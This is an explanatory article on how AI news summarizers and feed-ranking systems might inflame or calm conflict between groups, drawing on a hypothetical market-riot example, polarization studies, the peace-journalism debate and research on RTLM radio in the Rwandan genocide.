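# Can AI news intermediaries escalate or de-escalate conflict between groups?

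## What AI news intermediaries do and how coverage could affect conflict

An AI news intermediary is an AI system that stands between a news report and its reader. Some of these systems, such as ChatGPT and Google Gemini, summarize articles or answer questions about events. Others rank stories in social media feeds. Some of the news they handle is about conflict between groups, such as wars, riots and attacks on ethnic or religious minorities. Coverage of these events can affect how members of one group feel about another and, in some circumstances, whether they take part in violence. Economists, political scientists and psychologists have studied these effects for radio, television and social media, but research on AI systems is newer.

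An invented example shows how news can change before it reaches the reader. On a Saturday evening, a fight starts at the market in a town where two groups live, the Marens and the Odals. Three Odals and one Maren die, and eleven shops burn. A Maren newspaper leads with the dead Maren, a 19-year-old trader. It prints his name, an interview with his mother and a police officer's statement that Odal youths stabbed him. An Odal radio station's website leads with the three dead Odals and calls the attackers a mob. A news agency reports four deaths, adds that the town had doubled the fee for market stalls that week, and quotes elders of both groups appealing for calm.

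On Sunday a reader asks an assistant what happened. The assistant could answer, "Four people died in ethnic clashes on Saturday after Odal youths stabbed a 19-year-old Maren trader." It could also answer, "Four people died on Saturday in a fight at a market where the town had just doubled stall fees. Elders of both groups have appealed for calm."

Both answers draw only on the three reports. The first omits the police officer, so an accusation reads as a settled fact, and it counts the three Odals only as part of a total. The second leaves out who killed whom, and an Odal whose cousin died at the market could fairly call it evasive. The answers differ in framing, which is the choice of what to stress, what to omit and what to name as the cause. Framing guides how readers understand an event. AI summaries also contain plain errors, but an error-free summary can still frame an event in a way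 that favors one side.

### Retrieving, rewriting and ranking

An assistant that answers a question about recent news usually begins by retrieving sources. Software turns the question into one or more search queries, a search index returns a list of pages, and the software copies passages from a few of them into the text the language model works from. The search may miss the Odals' radio station because the station blocks AI companies from collecting its pages or publishes in a language that the index covers badly. The assistant then works from only the Maren newspaper and the agency, and the reader can't easily tell that the Odal station is missing.

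The model then generates new text from the passages and the question. If the three reports total 1,800 words and the answer is 60, the answer is about 97% shorter than its sources. The model's output determines which victims are named, whether the attribution "police said" remains, and which event comes first in the chain of causes. The wording of the question also affects the answer. "Why did the Odals attack the market?" assumes that the Odals were responsible, and an answer that accepts this premise will repeat it.

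Ranking changes who sees a news item and how soon, but not its text. A feed typically sorts posts by a score, often a prediction of how likely the user is to click, reply or share, but the score can be based on something else. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a ten-day field experiment on X in which researchers re-sorted participants' feeds. Their software identified political posts, including those about news, current events, officials and activists, then checked them for eight kinds of content, such as hostility toward the other party and support for partisan violence. This let the researchers vary how much of that content each participant saw. Participants rated their feelings toward the opposing party before and after.

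### How many people get news this way

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (June 2026) reports that 10% of people use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call it their main source. Use is highest in the youngest age group (17%) and lowest in the oldest (5%). It is also above average among people on the far left (16%) and far right (15%), which the institute attributes partly to their greater interest in news. Growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe.

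What people ask chatbots to do is directly relevant to how the news is framed. Among survey respondents who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, 35% get the latest news, 34% ask for summaries, and a third ask the chatbot to judge whether a source is reliable. Asked about their motives, 35% mentioned compiling stories from different outlets, which is the task in the market example.

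Just 4% of survey respondents say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. But these are percentages of all respondents, including people who never use chatbots for news. Only 9% used chatbots for news in the 27 markets where the question was asked, so roughly four in nine chatbot news users say they click through regularly. These self-reports may overstate how often people click. Even so, many chatbot news users do open the original reports, and they are more likely than users of search or social media to say they do so to verify the news.

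The survey covers only standalone chatbots, so it understates the total reach of AI summaries. Google also places generated summaries, called AI Overviews, above search results. For some queries about breaking news, it shows links to original reporting instead, but the summaries do appear when people search for background. A reader who searches for the market fight on Saturday night would probably see headlines. If they search on Wednesday for the reasons behind it, they may get a generated account of the causes.

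### Routes from coverage to violence

*Information and conflict* (Petrova and Tapsoba, 2025), a review of recent empirical research, describes media as influencing conflict through incentives, persuasion and coordination. Media can also influence conflict through people's beliefs about what others think. This fourth route deserves separate treatment because it can change what people do without changing their private opinions.

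Persuasion is the most familiar way coverage could affect conflict. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014), a study of radio during the Rwandan genocide, distinguishes two ways persuasion can work. Coverage may give listeners information they find credible and act on, such as a report that the other group is preparing an attack. It may also appeal to listeners' emotions without giving them any information. For example, dehumanizing language, which denies that members of a group are fully human, can make hurting them more appealing to a listener who has learned nothing new about them.

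Incentives are what an attacker can expect to gain or suffer. The Rwandan station made clear that the government would not punish people for killing Tutsis or stealing their property, and that Hutus who refused to join in would count as accomplices of the enemy. People could respond to these incentives without hating Tutsis. Ordinary news carries milder information of the same type. A would-be attacker can learn something about the risk of punishment from routine sentences such as "Police have made no arrests" or "a court jailed six men for the last riot", which are the kind that a 60-word summary drops.

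Coordination matters because attacking in a crowd is safer than attacking alone. Suppose a hundred men would each join a raid if they expected fifty others to come. They may all stay home if each hears the call privately and does not know who else has heard it, but they may all come if the call goes out on a station that everyone knows the others listen to. Yanagizawa-Drott (2012), in an earlier version of *Propaganda and Conflict*, built a model in which mass media raise participation this way, in addition to any effect of the content. This effect seems weaker for a chatbot than for a radio station, because a chatbot's answer reaches one person, who cannot tell whether the neighbors received the same one. A post at the top of a feed, with a visible count of shares, is closer to a broadcast.

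The best illustration of the fourth route is an experiment in the Pittsburgh area. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, recruited 1,600 people from the area and told each of them either that Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area in the 2016 presidential election or that Hillary Clinton had won Pittsburgh's county. Both statements were true. They then offered each participant a dollar to authorize a donation to a strongly anti-immigration organization, at no cost to the participant. They promised half the participants anonymity and gave the other half reason to think that people from their area would see their decision.

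| | Told that Clinton won the county | Told that Trump won the metropolitan area |
|---|---|---|
| Donated in private | 30% | 31% |
| Donated in public | 20% | 33% |

The choice of fact shifted donations by 13 percentage points when they were public but made no difference when they were private. Participants who had read about Trump's win also guessed that a larger share of local voters held anti-immigrant views (50.1% versus 42.6%), though the researchers asked for these guesses after the donation, which may have influenced them. In a second experiment, Democrats divided two dollars with a stranger who had donated publicly. They gave the stranger more if they had read that Trump won in the stranger's area, apparently because the donation then revealed less about the stranger's real opinions.

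Bursztyn and colleagues measured donations, which are very different from assaults, but they changed behavior toward an out-group just by choosing one accurate sentence over another. An AI assistant makes similar choices in every summary. For example, "Thousands marched against the Odals" and "most Marens stayed away from the march" can both be true of the same afternoon.

### From wording to violence

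Research on these routes measures four outcomes: the wording of coverage, readers' feelings about the other group, support for violence (stated approval of physically harming members of a group), and violence itself. Each could lead to the next, but most studies measure one or two of them. Each step needs its own evidence, because hostile wording may not make readers feel hostile, and hostile feelings may not lead to attacks.

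Researchers often measure feelings toward a group with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate the group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The usual measure of affective polarization is the gap between someone's ratings of their own party and the other party, so a person who rates them 80 and 32 has a gap of 48 points. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American adults discussed a political issue with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. The average gap beforehand was 47.5 points. A chatbot that agreed while posing as a member of the other party narrowed the gap by 5.3 points compared with one that agreed while posing as a member of the participant's own party. Warmth toward the other party rose by 4.3 points and warmth toward the participant's own party fell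 by 1.0, which would move the person in the example to roughly 79 for their own party and 36 for the other.

A chatbot from the participant's own party that disagreed also narrowed the gap, by 3.1 points, mainly because people cooled toward their own side. The gap can therefore shrink without people feeling much warmer toward opponents, which would do little to reassure an Odal shopkeeper. The differences in warmth had faded when the researchers asked again at least four weeks later.

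Reducing animosity between groups does not always reduce support for violence. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) tested short online treatments on 32,059 American Democrats and Republicans. Twenty-three of the 25 reduced animosity toward the other party, but only five reduced support for partisan violence. Showing people sympathetic individuals from the other party and reminding them of a shared identity reduced animosity, while correcting false beliefs about what the other party thinks and presenting politicians' statements in favor of democratic principles reduced support for violence.

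Effects on different measures can be compared in standard deviations (SDs), which express how far people's answers usually lie from the average. In the group that received no treatment, animosity averaged 68.1 on a 100-point scale, with an SD of 20.5. The strongest treatment cut it by 10.5 points, or about half an SD. Support for violence averaged 10.8, with an SD of 20.3, and the strongest treatment cut it by 2.8 points, or about a seventh of an SD. Because the scale stops at zero, an SD nearly twice the average means that most people answered close to zero and a minority far above it. The average gives little information about that minority, the group most likely to include people willing to hurt someone.

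Committing violence is a further step after approving of it. An attack risks injury and prison, which a survey answer does not, and most people recoil from harming a neighbor. People can also take part in violence without approving of it, for example if they join a raid for the loot or because they fear what will happen if they refuse. Violence is also rare, which makes it hard to study with surveys. If one person in 10,000 commits an attack in a given year, a survey of 2,000 people will probably include no attackers.

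Researchers cannot ethically assign villages to receive broadcasts that call for murder, so they look for natural experiments, in which chance circumstances determine who is exposed. In a hypothetical example, a hundred villages are the same distance from a transmitter, but hills block the signal to half of them. If the villages with reception average 12 attacks and the others average 10, the broadcasts appear to have caused the extra two, provided that the hills have no other connection with violence. Yanagizawa-Drott used Rwanda's hills in this way and found that reception was not associated with other features of the villages, such as population density or distance from a main road.

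Such accidents are rarer with AI assistants, because new features tend to reach whole countries at once. In March 2026, Google's AI Overviews were available in every market the Reuters Institute surveyed except France. A researcher could compare France with its neighbors, but France differs from them in many ways besides its search results.

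## Four views on what news systems can do to a conflict

Few studies trace the effects of AI news systems as far as violence, so people who argue about these systems rely on their beliefs about radio, newspapers and social media. Genocide-prevention officials and human rights organizations say that hostile media helps cause violence, and that anyone who amplifies it shares responsibility. Some researchers answer that whether people kill depends on leaders, armed groups and war, and that media usually adds little. Advocates of peace journalism and of new ranking methods want news and feeds designed to reduce hostility. Their critics reply that news should be accurate and that trying to manage readers' attitudes corrupts it. A person can hold several of these views at once.

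### Amplifiers of hostile media share responsibility

Adama Dieng, whose job is to help prevent genocide in Africa, said on the International Day for Countering Hate Speech that mass violence begins with ideas and prejudice, not with "the first bullet or the first victim" (*Statement by H.E. Adama Dieng, African Union Special Envoy*, 2026). In a message for the same day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI intensifies hate speech and that too many algorithms reward outrage (quoted in UN News, *Hate speech is ‘first step down the path of dehumanisation’*, 2026).

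These are partly claims about the order of events. *The UN Strategy and Plan of Action* likewise describes hate speech as a precursor to atrocity crimes over the past 75 years. But hate speech could precede killing without causing it, for example because the same leaders plan both. To establish that the speech caused deaths, researchers would have to show that fewer people would have died if it had reached fewer listeners.

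Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) makes a more detailed case about Facebook in Myanmar, where in 2017 the security forces killed thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. Facebook's owner, now called Meta, earns more from advertising when people spend longer on the site. Inflammatory posts hold people's attention, so software that ranks posts for engagement promotes them. Amnesty concludes that Meta not only hosted incitement against the Rohingya but used software that delivered it to users, including those most likely to act on it. Under the human rights standards Amnesty applies, a company that contributes to a harm owes the victims a remedy.

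Amnesty accuses Meta of contributing directly to harm by amplifying hatred, and indirectly to killing, torture and the destruction of homes by enabling and encouraging the military. Proof that Facebook had no effect on the killings would refute only the accusation of indirect contribution, because Amnesty counts the spread of such hatred as a harm in itself.

The argument also depends on the difference between hosting content and amplifying it. Amnesty quotes a 2019 internal Meta memo which accepts that the company will never remove everything harmful but says it can "stop magnifying harmful content by giving it unnatural distribution". An AI assistant goes further than a feed when it turns a newspaper's accusation into a new sentence without a source, such as "Odal youths stabbed a 19-year-old Maren trader". If a company is responsible for promoting someone else's post, it is hard to see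 why it would be less responsible for a sentence its own system wrote.

People who hold this view do not necessarily want censorship. Alice Nderitu, a former UN adviser on genocide prevention, warned in UN News' *Genocide prevention adviser warns of global threat posed by hate speech* that blanket bans and internet shutdowns can silence people who work against hatred. *Evolving Technologies and Atrocity Prevention* (2026), from the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, says that AI and other digital technologies can also help prevent atrocities, for example by documenting early warning signs.

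The claim about violence would be doubtful if places that received hostile media were no more violent than otherwise similar places that did not, or if the worst violence usually came before the worst broadcasts.

### Leaders, armed groups and war decide whether people kill

In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus argues against treating hate radio in the Rwandan genocide as a "hypodermic needle" that injected ideas into a passive public, as many accounts do. He writes that decades of research on political communication, most of it about voting, have found no effects nearly that strong. He also objects that such accounts portray listeners as simply obeying and isolate radio from everything else that was happening.

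Straus attributes the genocide mainly to a civil war that resumed after the president's assassination, a state that could mobilize people in every locality, and a long history of ethnic categories. Local officials and violent young men then recruited others face to face. He thinks RTLM, the hate station, had "marginal and conditional effects": it prompted some attacks, helped elites coordinate and signaled who held power. Other researchers dispute his estimate of the station's influence. Straus also says that broadcasters who incited violence deserve punishment, even though he does not consider them a main cause of the genocide.

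*Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018) reviews research which found that propaganda often influences only people who already agree with it, but gives three reasons why this may not hold in wartime. First, propaganda can signal to people already inclined to violence that nobody will punish them, which requires no change of belief. Second, fighting makes ethnic identity more important to people, so propaganda that appeals to it may work better. Third, extreme warnings can seem reasonable when ignoring them could lead to great harm. For example, a Maren father may think there is only a one in twenty chance that the Odals are about to burn his street, and still join a raid on them because his children live there.

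Those exceptions weaken the comparison with voting, because few voters in a peaceful election believe that a wrong choice will get their family killed that night.

Danning worked for FIRE, an American free-speech organization. In FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, he accepts that some broadcasts helped killers find victims, but doubts that broadcasts made ordinary people hate and kill their neighbors. If an AI assistant gave attackers the same kind of help, a calm tone would do little to prevent the harm. An accurate answer to "Where have the Odal families gone?" could help someone who has already decided to attack them.

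A claim that effects are conditional is harder to refute, because its defenders can explain away almost any result unless they say in advance which conditions matter. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), a post on a political science blog, points out that an estimate of radio's average effect cannot disprove Straus's claim that radio mattered only in a wider context of violence. Suppose hostile coverage adds four attacks in each village where a militia is recruiting and none anywhere else. If half the villages have a militia, the average is two extra attacks per village, which is what Straus would expect. Better evidence against his claim would be an equally large effect in villages without a militia, or among listeners who had shown no hostility before.

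### News and feeds can be built to reduce hostility

The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung coined the term "peace journalism" in the 1970s. He criticized war reporting for, among other things, neglecting context and peace initiatives. Jake Lynch and Annabel McGoldrick, two British journalists who took up the idea, wanted editors and reporters to make choices that let society "consider and value non-violent responses to conflict". Supporters and critics debated the approach in *The peace journalism controversy* (2007), an issue of the journal *conflict & communication online*.

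Lynch's main argument in *Peace Journalism and its discontents* (2007) is that reporters have no neutral option. There are far more facts than any report can hold, and he says journalists tend to leave out the same kinds each time. Armed groups learn these habits and plan their actions around the coverage they expect, so reporters affect a conflict even when they only mean to observe it. Lynch concludes that conflict research is a better basis for choosing what to report than the news industry's unexamined conventions.

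Researchers such as Aviv Ovadya and Jonathan Stray have applied similar thinking to feeds. They favor bridging-based ranking, which promotes posts that get good responses from people on opposing sides. A platform has to order posts somehow, and ordering them by predicted clicks is already a choice with social effects. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that platforms should not assume they must give up engagement to get a calmer public. The team's own trial produced a small reduction in polarization.

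The team expects larger effects if a platform adopts such a system for everyone. People who become less hostile may share hostile material with their friends less often, and journalists and politicians may change what they write once outrage no longer attracts an audience. Both effects are plausible, but they would appear only if much of a network changed at once, so an experiment that alters the feeds of scattered volunteers can't confirm them.

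In *Situating peace journalism in journalism studies*, Hanitzsch (2007) doubts that peace journalism is practical. Journalists lack the time, staff and space for it, and one reporter cannot change how a newsroom works. Readers can also switch to other outlets. Hanitzsch recalls that a unionist and a nationalist newspaper in Northern Ireland published joint editorials in 1997 and 1998 to reconcile their communities. Many subscribers felt betrayed and said they would cancel.

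AI removes some of these obstacles and worsens others. A company can change the answers millions of people receive by changing one instruction, without having to persuade any editors. But a 60-word summary has even less room for background than a newspaper story, and a user who finds an assistant preachy can switch to another.

The case for calming would fail if coverage designed to calm left people as hostile as before, or if its effects faded within weeks. The case for using it to prevent violence would also fail if people came to like the other group more but remained just as willing to see its members hurt. Most treatments in the 2024 megastudy produced this pattern.

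### News should be accurate and leave attitudes alone

David Loyn spent more than 25 years as a foreign correspondent, mostly for the BBC. In *Good journalism or peace journalism?*, he concedes that perfect truth is out of reach but defends objectivity as a method. He argues that reporters should strip away as much of their own perspective as they can. Reporters who set out to promote peace have chosen a perspective before they arrive, so he thinks they will be less objective than they could be.

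Galtung blamed the press for failing to report a 1991 peace plan for the Balkans. Loyn replies that reporters ignored it because the leaders on the ground were already set on war and the plan had no chance. Giving it prominence, he argues, would have misled the audience about where the conflict was heading.

Loyn also doubts that reporters can predict which stories will calm a conflict. In Northern Ireland, negotiators made progress in secret while politicians took hard lines in public. Loyn believes that publicity would have ended the talks, so a reporter who went looking for peacemakers might have done harm. Lynch had written that journalists share "an unknowable proportion of the responsibility for what happens next", which Loyn considers an impossible burden. An AI developer is no better placed to make such predictions, and makes them for many conflicts at once.

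Loyn also argues that to trust a reporter, an audience needs to know that the reporter's only aim is to explain what is going on. He asks how the BBC could have run a language service with Serb, Croat, Bosnian and Albanian staff if its reporters had been free to take sides. An assistant that serves both Maren and Odal users is in a similar position, and neither group would trust it for long if it seemed to be steering them.

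Hanitzsch reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He objects that journalists set their own goals, whereas people in public relations serve a cause or a client, so campaigners who want to use communication to promote peace should call their work "Peace PR". He can't accuse peace journalists of departing from the one true version of events, because he doesn't believe there is one. Lynch answers that although every account of a conflict is fallible, some are more fallible than others, and knowing how conflicts work helps a reporter tell them apart.

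The views differ much less on ordinary practice. Hanitzsch says that good journalism already provides background, includes the views of all parties, exposes lies on every side and reports the suffering of civilians. Kempf, who edited the debate, goes further in *Peace journalism* (2007) and calls peace journalism a prerequisite of good journalism. The remaining dispute is about true and relevant facts that are also inflammatory, such as the ethnicity of the men who stabbed the trader.

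This view combines a rule that news should have no purpose beyond telling people what happened with a prediction that attempts to calm readers will make reports less accurate or less trusted. Evidence can show that following the rule does harm, but not that the rule is false. Researchers can test the prediction by writing two summaries of the same event, one of them meant to calm readers, then checking both against the sources and asking readers which they trust. Lynch's argument raises a different problem, because if the ordinary choice of what to report already shapes readers' attitudes, it may be impossible to avoid influencing them.

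### How the views depend on each other

People who blame hostile media for conflict and people who want media to calm it both assume that coverage has sizeable effects. If the wording of a summary barely changes what readers do, it matters little whether the answer accuses the Odals or quotes the elders. But evidence for one effect is not necessarily evidence for the other. Fear may be easier to raise than to lower, in which case a company could have strong reasons to avoid inflaming a conflict but little ability to calm one.

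Because violence is so rare, an effect that matters can look tiny. If hostile summaries turned one reader in 100,000 into an attacker, there would be 100 new attackers among ten million readers.

By contrast, someone can believe that coverage has small effects or object to managing attitudes without holding the other view. Hanitzsch holds both. Loyn objects to peace journalism but believes that coverage can have grave consequences. He says that western governments began demonizing the Taliban, that journalists came to join in, and that this strengthened the hardliners who hosted the planners of the September 11 attacks. He recommends fuller context. Straus's account of why Rwandans killed contains no rule about how reporters should write, so someone who agrees with it could still want calmer summaries out of consideration for the bereaved.

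### The points that divide them

- Does coverage change the amount of violence, or only what people feel? Amnesty's more serious accusation requires an effect on violence. Straus accepts one, but says it was marginal and depended on the war and the people organizing the killing.

- Does wording matter apart from dislike? A writer who calls the Odals rats may make readers more willing to hurt them, or may only reveal a hatred that writer and readers already share. If it is the latter, an assistant that removes the word leaves the danger much as it was.

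- Does AI change the features that made older media influential? An assistant's private answers are less use than a broadcast for coordinating a crowd, but their usually neutral tone could make a slanted answer more believable. Unlike a partisan station, an assistant may also serve both sides of a conflict.

- Does deliberate calming work? It can backfire. Meta released stickers that users in Myanmar could place on hateful posts to promote peace. According to an activist whom Amnesty International cites, Facebook's software counted the stickers as a sign of enjoyment and showed the posts to more people.

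- Does calming cost accuracy? Loyn expects that it will, and Kempf thinks the two can go together. The market example offers some support to each. The calmer answer concealed who had killed whom, but adding "police said" to the accusing one would have made it both calmer and more accurate.

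## Radio and the killings in Rwanda

The Rwandan genocide is the standard example of a broadcaster adding to violence and not only to hostility. From April to July 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians from the Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority, along with many Hutus who opposed the killing. A popular radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), encouraged the killing throughout. Researchers disagree about how many people took part because of its broadcasts.

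### The station and its broadcasts

The genocide took place during a civil war. In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army of mostly Tutsi refugees, invaded from Uganda. The RPF signed a peace agreement with the Hutu president, Juvénal Habyarimana, in August 1993. Hutu hardliners had put RTLM on the air a month earlier. *Studying “Radio Machete”* (Richards, Baele and Coan, 2019) describes the station as a reaction to the peace accords and to the state broadcaster, Radio Rwanda, which was then nonpartisan. One of RTLM's founders, Ferdinand Nahimana, had run the government agency that regulated the media. He wrote editorials for the station and gave its journalists scripts to read. An international tribunal later convicted him of inciting genocide.

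RTLM drew listeners with popular music, phone-in shows and gossip. *Echoes of violence* (Li, 2004) calls it the most popular station in the country during the genocide. Listeners trusted its news more than Radio Rwanda's. On April 6, 1994, attackers shot down the president's plane. The next morning Radio Rwanda apparently played only classical music, while RTLM reported on the situation. Within days extremists had seized the government, and RTLM in effect became its voice.

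Much of the inflammatory content took the form of news. Mary Kimani, who analyzed 72 taped broadcasts, found that the most common inflammatory statements were reports of RPF atrocities, allegations that Tutsis in the region were taking part in the war or a conspiracy, and allegations that the RPF wanted power over Hutus. A report of an atrocity can inflame listeners even if it is true and insults no one. Combined with the claim that Tutsi civilians were working with the RPF, such reports gave listeners a reason to fear their Tutsi neighbors. Presenters also called Tutsis cockroaches and demanded their extermination. They sometimes told killers where to find particular people, or read out the license plate numbers of those trying to escape.

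*African Media Portrayals of the 1994 Genocide Against the Tutsi* (Chambers and Wahutu, 2024) compared 21 RTLM transcripts from the first month with 96 newspaper articles from Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria, and found that they shared some narratives. The newspapers mostly described a civil war and an ethnic conflict, and rarely a genocide. Nobody has accused Kenyan newspapers of causing the killings, so this framing alone can't have caused them.

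### Comparing villages on either side of a hill

RTLM's main transmitter stood on Mount Muhe in the northwest, with a weaker one in the capital, Kigali. Simply comparing violence near the transmitters with violence far away would be misleading, because the founders probably chose sites that reached sympathetic Hutus. The northwest was a political base of the hardliners. It also had fewer Tutsis to attack, and the RPF advanced from the north, so violence was greater in the south and the comparison could make the station look harmless.

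Yanagizawa-Drott instead compared villages within the same commune, a unit of local government. He adjusted for each village's distance from the transmitter, its altitude and how hilly it was, so the remaining differences in reception depended mainly on whether a hill happened to stand between the village and the transmitter. He used engineering software to predict the signal in every 90-meter square and calculated the share of each village's area where an ordinary radio could pick up RTLM. This share averaged 18.5% across 1,065 villages, with a standard deviation of 22.5 percentage points.

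To measure participation, he counted prosecutions in the gacaca courts, the local courts that Rwanda set up in 2001 to try genocide cases. They prosecuted about 77,000 people as leaders, organizers or members of armed groups, which he calls militia violence, and about 432,000 others for what he calls individual violence. Both labels are imprecise, since most "individual" killers acted in groups and, as Danning notes, the militia category included people accused of rape or sexual torture.

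Courts prosecuted 12–13% more people where radio coverage was one standard deviation higher, or about 48 more people in a village with the average of 388 prosecutions. The increase was 13–14% for militia violence and 10–11% for individual violence, though the estimate for individual violence is not statistically significant at the usual level.

Prosecutions are an imperfect count of killers. If RTLM led to more deaths, fewer witnesses survived to accuse anyone, so prosecutions would understate its effect. They could also overstate it, because the new, Tutsi-led government took over Radio Rwanda after the war, and its broadcasts may have encouraged survivors to bring cases. If villages that received RTLM also received Radio Rwanda well, they might have had more prosecutions without more violence.

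Yanagizawa-Drott therefore repeated the analysis with Radio Rwanda's signal, as a placebo test, and found no significant effect on prosecutions. He also used a household survey from 1999–2000 in which mothers reported how many of their children had died. Deaths were higher where RTLM reception was better, mainly among sons, whom the killers targeted more often. The pattern appeared only in families who had lived in the village during the genocide. This is good evidence that the link between RTLM and prosecutions doesn't just reflect how the courts worked.

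The placebo test is weaker evidence that RTLM's content made the difference. Richards and colleagues point out that RTLM and Radio Rwanda exchanged staff, that RTLM used Radio Rwanda's equipment, and that moderates gradually left Radio Rwanda. They write that both stations were airing similarly extremist content by the time the genocide began. Yanagizawa-Drott describes Radio Rwanda as much less extreme and largely inactive in the opening weeks. If Richards and colleagues are right, Radio Rwanda's signal should have raised violence too, and it is unclear why it didn't. The estimate of Radio Rwanda's effect is also imprecise. Its margin of error for total violence includes an effect as large as RTLM's. The contrast between the stations is clearer for militia violence, where the margin of error excludes an effect that large.

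### From village estimates to 51,000 people

Militia violence was also higher in villages whose neighbors could receive RTLM. When the share of people within 10 kilometers who had reception rose by one standard deviation, militia participation in the village rose by about 48%. Reception farther away made no difference, and neighbors' reception had no clear effect on individual violence.

Measurement error probably explains little of this spillover. If the software misjudged a village's own reception, the figures for its neighbors could partly correct the mistake and create the appearance of spillover, but Yanagizawa-Drott calculated that errors of a plausible size would produce a coefficient of about 0.16, far below the 2.04 he found. He suggests that listeners recruited people in nearby villages or passed on what they had heard. Some of the spillover may also come from killers who travelled.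 Gacaca courts handled crimes where they took place, so a man who heard RTLM at home and killed someone in the next village would be counted there. One killer told the journalist Jean Hatzfeld that militia reinforcements arrived from surrounding areas in motor vehicles.

To get a national total, Yanagizawa-Drott used these estimates to predict how many people the courts would have prosecuted if no village had received RTLM. Take a village with 20% coverage and 100 prosecutions for individual violence. By his estimate, that much coverage raises prosecutions by about 9%, so without the station there would have been 92, and the other eight count as its effect. Adding up such differences for the whole country gives these rounded figures:

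| | People prosecuted | Attributed to RTLM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militia violence, direct effect | 77,300 | 6,000 | 7.7% |
| Militia violence, spillover | (same people) | 16,500 | 21.3% |
| Individual violence | 432,600 | 28,300 | 6.5% |
| Total | 509,800 | 50,700 | 9.9% |

Spillovers account for more militia violence than direct effects do because many more people live near a village than in it. The average village had 4,850 inhabitants, and about 97,000 people lived in other villages within 10 kilometers. Each additional person with reception had only about a fifth as much effect on neighboring villages as on their own.

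The total of about 51,000 people is very uncertain. Yanagizawa-Drott reports a standard deviation for it that implies a range of very roughly 9,000 to 93,000 people, or 2% to 18% of participants. Individual violence accounts for more than half of the total, and the range for that part just includes zero. The militia estimate is more certain, at roughly 10,000 to 35,000 people.

There are no reliable village-level data on deaths, so none of these figures counts them. If deaths rose in proportion to prosecutions, RTLM would account for about 50,000 Tutsi deaths, but Yanagizawa-Drott calls that assumption speculative.

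### The range, the timing and the killers' own accounts

Before this study, many writers had credited the station with far more influence. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN force in Rwanda, wrote that radio there was "akin to the voice of God". Straus tested such claims using evidence on where people could hear RTLM, when the killing started and what perpetrators told him.

The genocide took place across Rwanda, but RTLM's signal did not reach large parts of the country where people carried out massacres. At the founders' trial, a Rwandan radio technician testified that the station's two transmitters reached Kigali, a few areas south and east of it, and some areas in the west. Yanagizawa-Drott's more detailed map of reception also shows limited coverage, with no signal in four-fifths of the average village.

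Straus then asked whether violence began earliest where people could hear the station. He did not know its exact range, so he compared the dates when killing started with four possible ranges. None matched the dates well. Violence began early in most places within the range the technician described, but it began just as early in many places outside it.

The timing of the broadcasts also counts against a large effect. Most of the killing took place in the first month, while the most extreme broadcasts on record date from mid-May onward. But Straus had 34 translated transcripts, and only four of them certainly came from the month when most victims died. He acknowledges that broadcasts from April may have been worse than those four. Richards and colleagues have since listed 251 RTLM transcripts in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, but 147 of them have no available translation.

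His interviews are more informative. In 2002 he surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed, chosen at random in 15 prisons across the country. About 85% of those who answered said radio had not led them to take part. Nobody named it as their most important reason. Most said someone had recruited them in person, for example at home, in a bar or at a market. However, the 15% who said radio had influenced them were more likely to have led attacks and to have committed more violence.

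Convicts have reasons to misrepresent their motives. Blaming the authorities might make them seem less guilty, but so would blaming the radio. A more serious limitation is that people can report only the influences they noticed. If a broadcast persuaded one militia leader and he recruited 20 neighbors, all 20 could honestly say that radio had not influenced them.

Straus concluded that the station's effect was "marginal but real". He repeated the judgment in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), five years after Yanagizawa-Drott's study appeared.

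### Reception and listening

Danning argues that Yanagizawa-Drott measured the wrong thing, because the study records where people could receive RTLM and there are no data on who listened. Rwandans heard radio in bars, taxis, markets and neighbors' houses, and many farmed on slopes where the signal was better than at home. One militia member, whose village may have had almost no coverage on the map, spent his mornings on the roof of his shop listening to the radio, then told people what he had heard.

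This mismatch would normally hide a real effect rather than create a false one. Danning gives the example of two villages in the same commune, Vumbi with about 5% coverage and Kibingo with 13%. If everyone in both villages listened equally because they all worked in high fields, the gap in coverage would cause no gap in violence, and many such pairs would pull the estimated effect toward zero.

The 12–13% is the effect of a wider signal, and the effect of listening could be larger. The national total may also be too low, because the calculation treats a village with no signal as exposed only through its neighbors. If people there walked up a hill to listen, the total leaves out anything they did as a result.

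One part of the objection could bias the estimate in either direction. A government program had encouraged rural families to settle on hillsides or in valley bottoms, where reception is worse. If terrain affected where people settled, and settlement patterns affected violence, the errors in predicted reception would not be random. Yanagizawa-Drott's adjustments for terrain reduce this risk but can't eliminate it.

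Danning also finds it suspicious that 34% of households owned a radio when RTLM's signal reached only about 20% of people. But Radio Rwanda's signal covered 86% of the average village, so many families had reason to own a radio even if they couldn't receive RTLM.

He then tested whether reception helps predict violence. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three-quarters of the villages and used it to predict prosecutions in the rest, repeating this with 100 random divisions of the data. Given two villages, the model picked the one with more prosecutions 64.4% of the time with the reception data and 64.5% without it.

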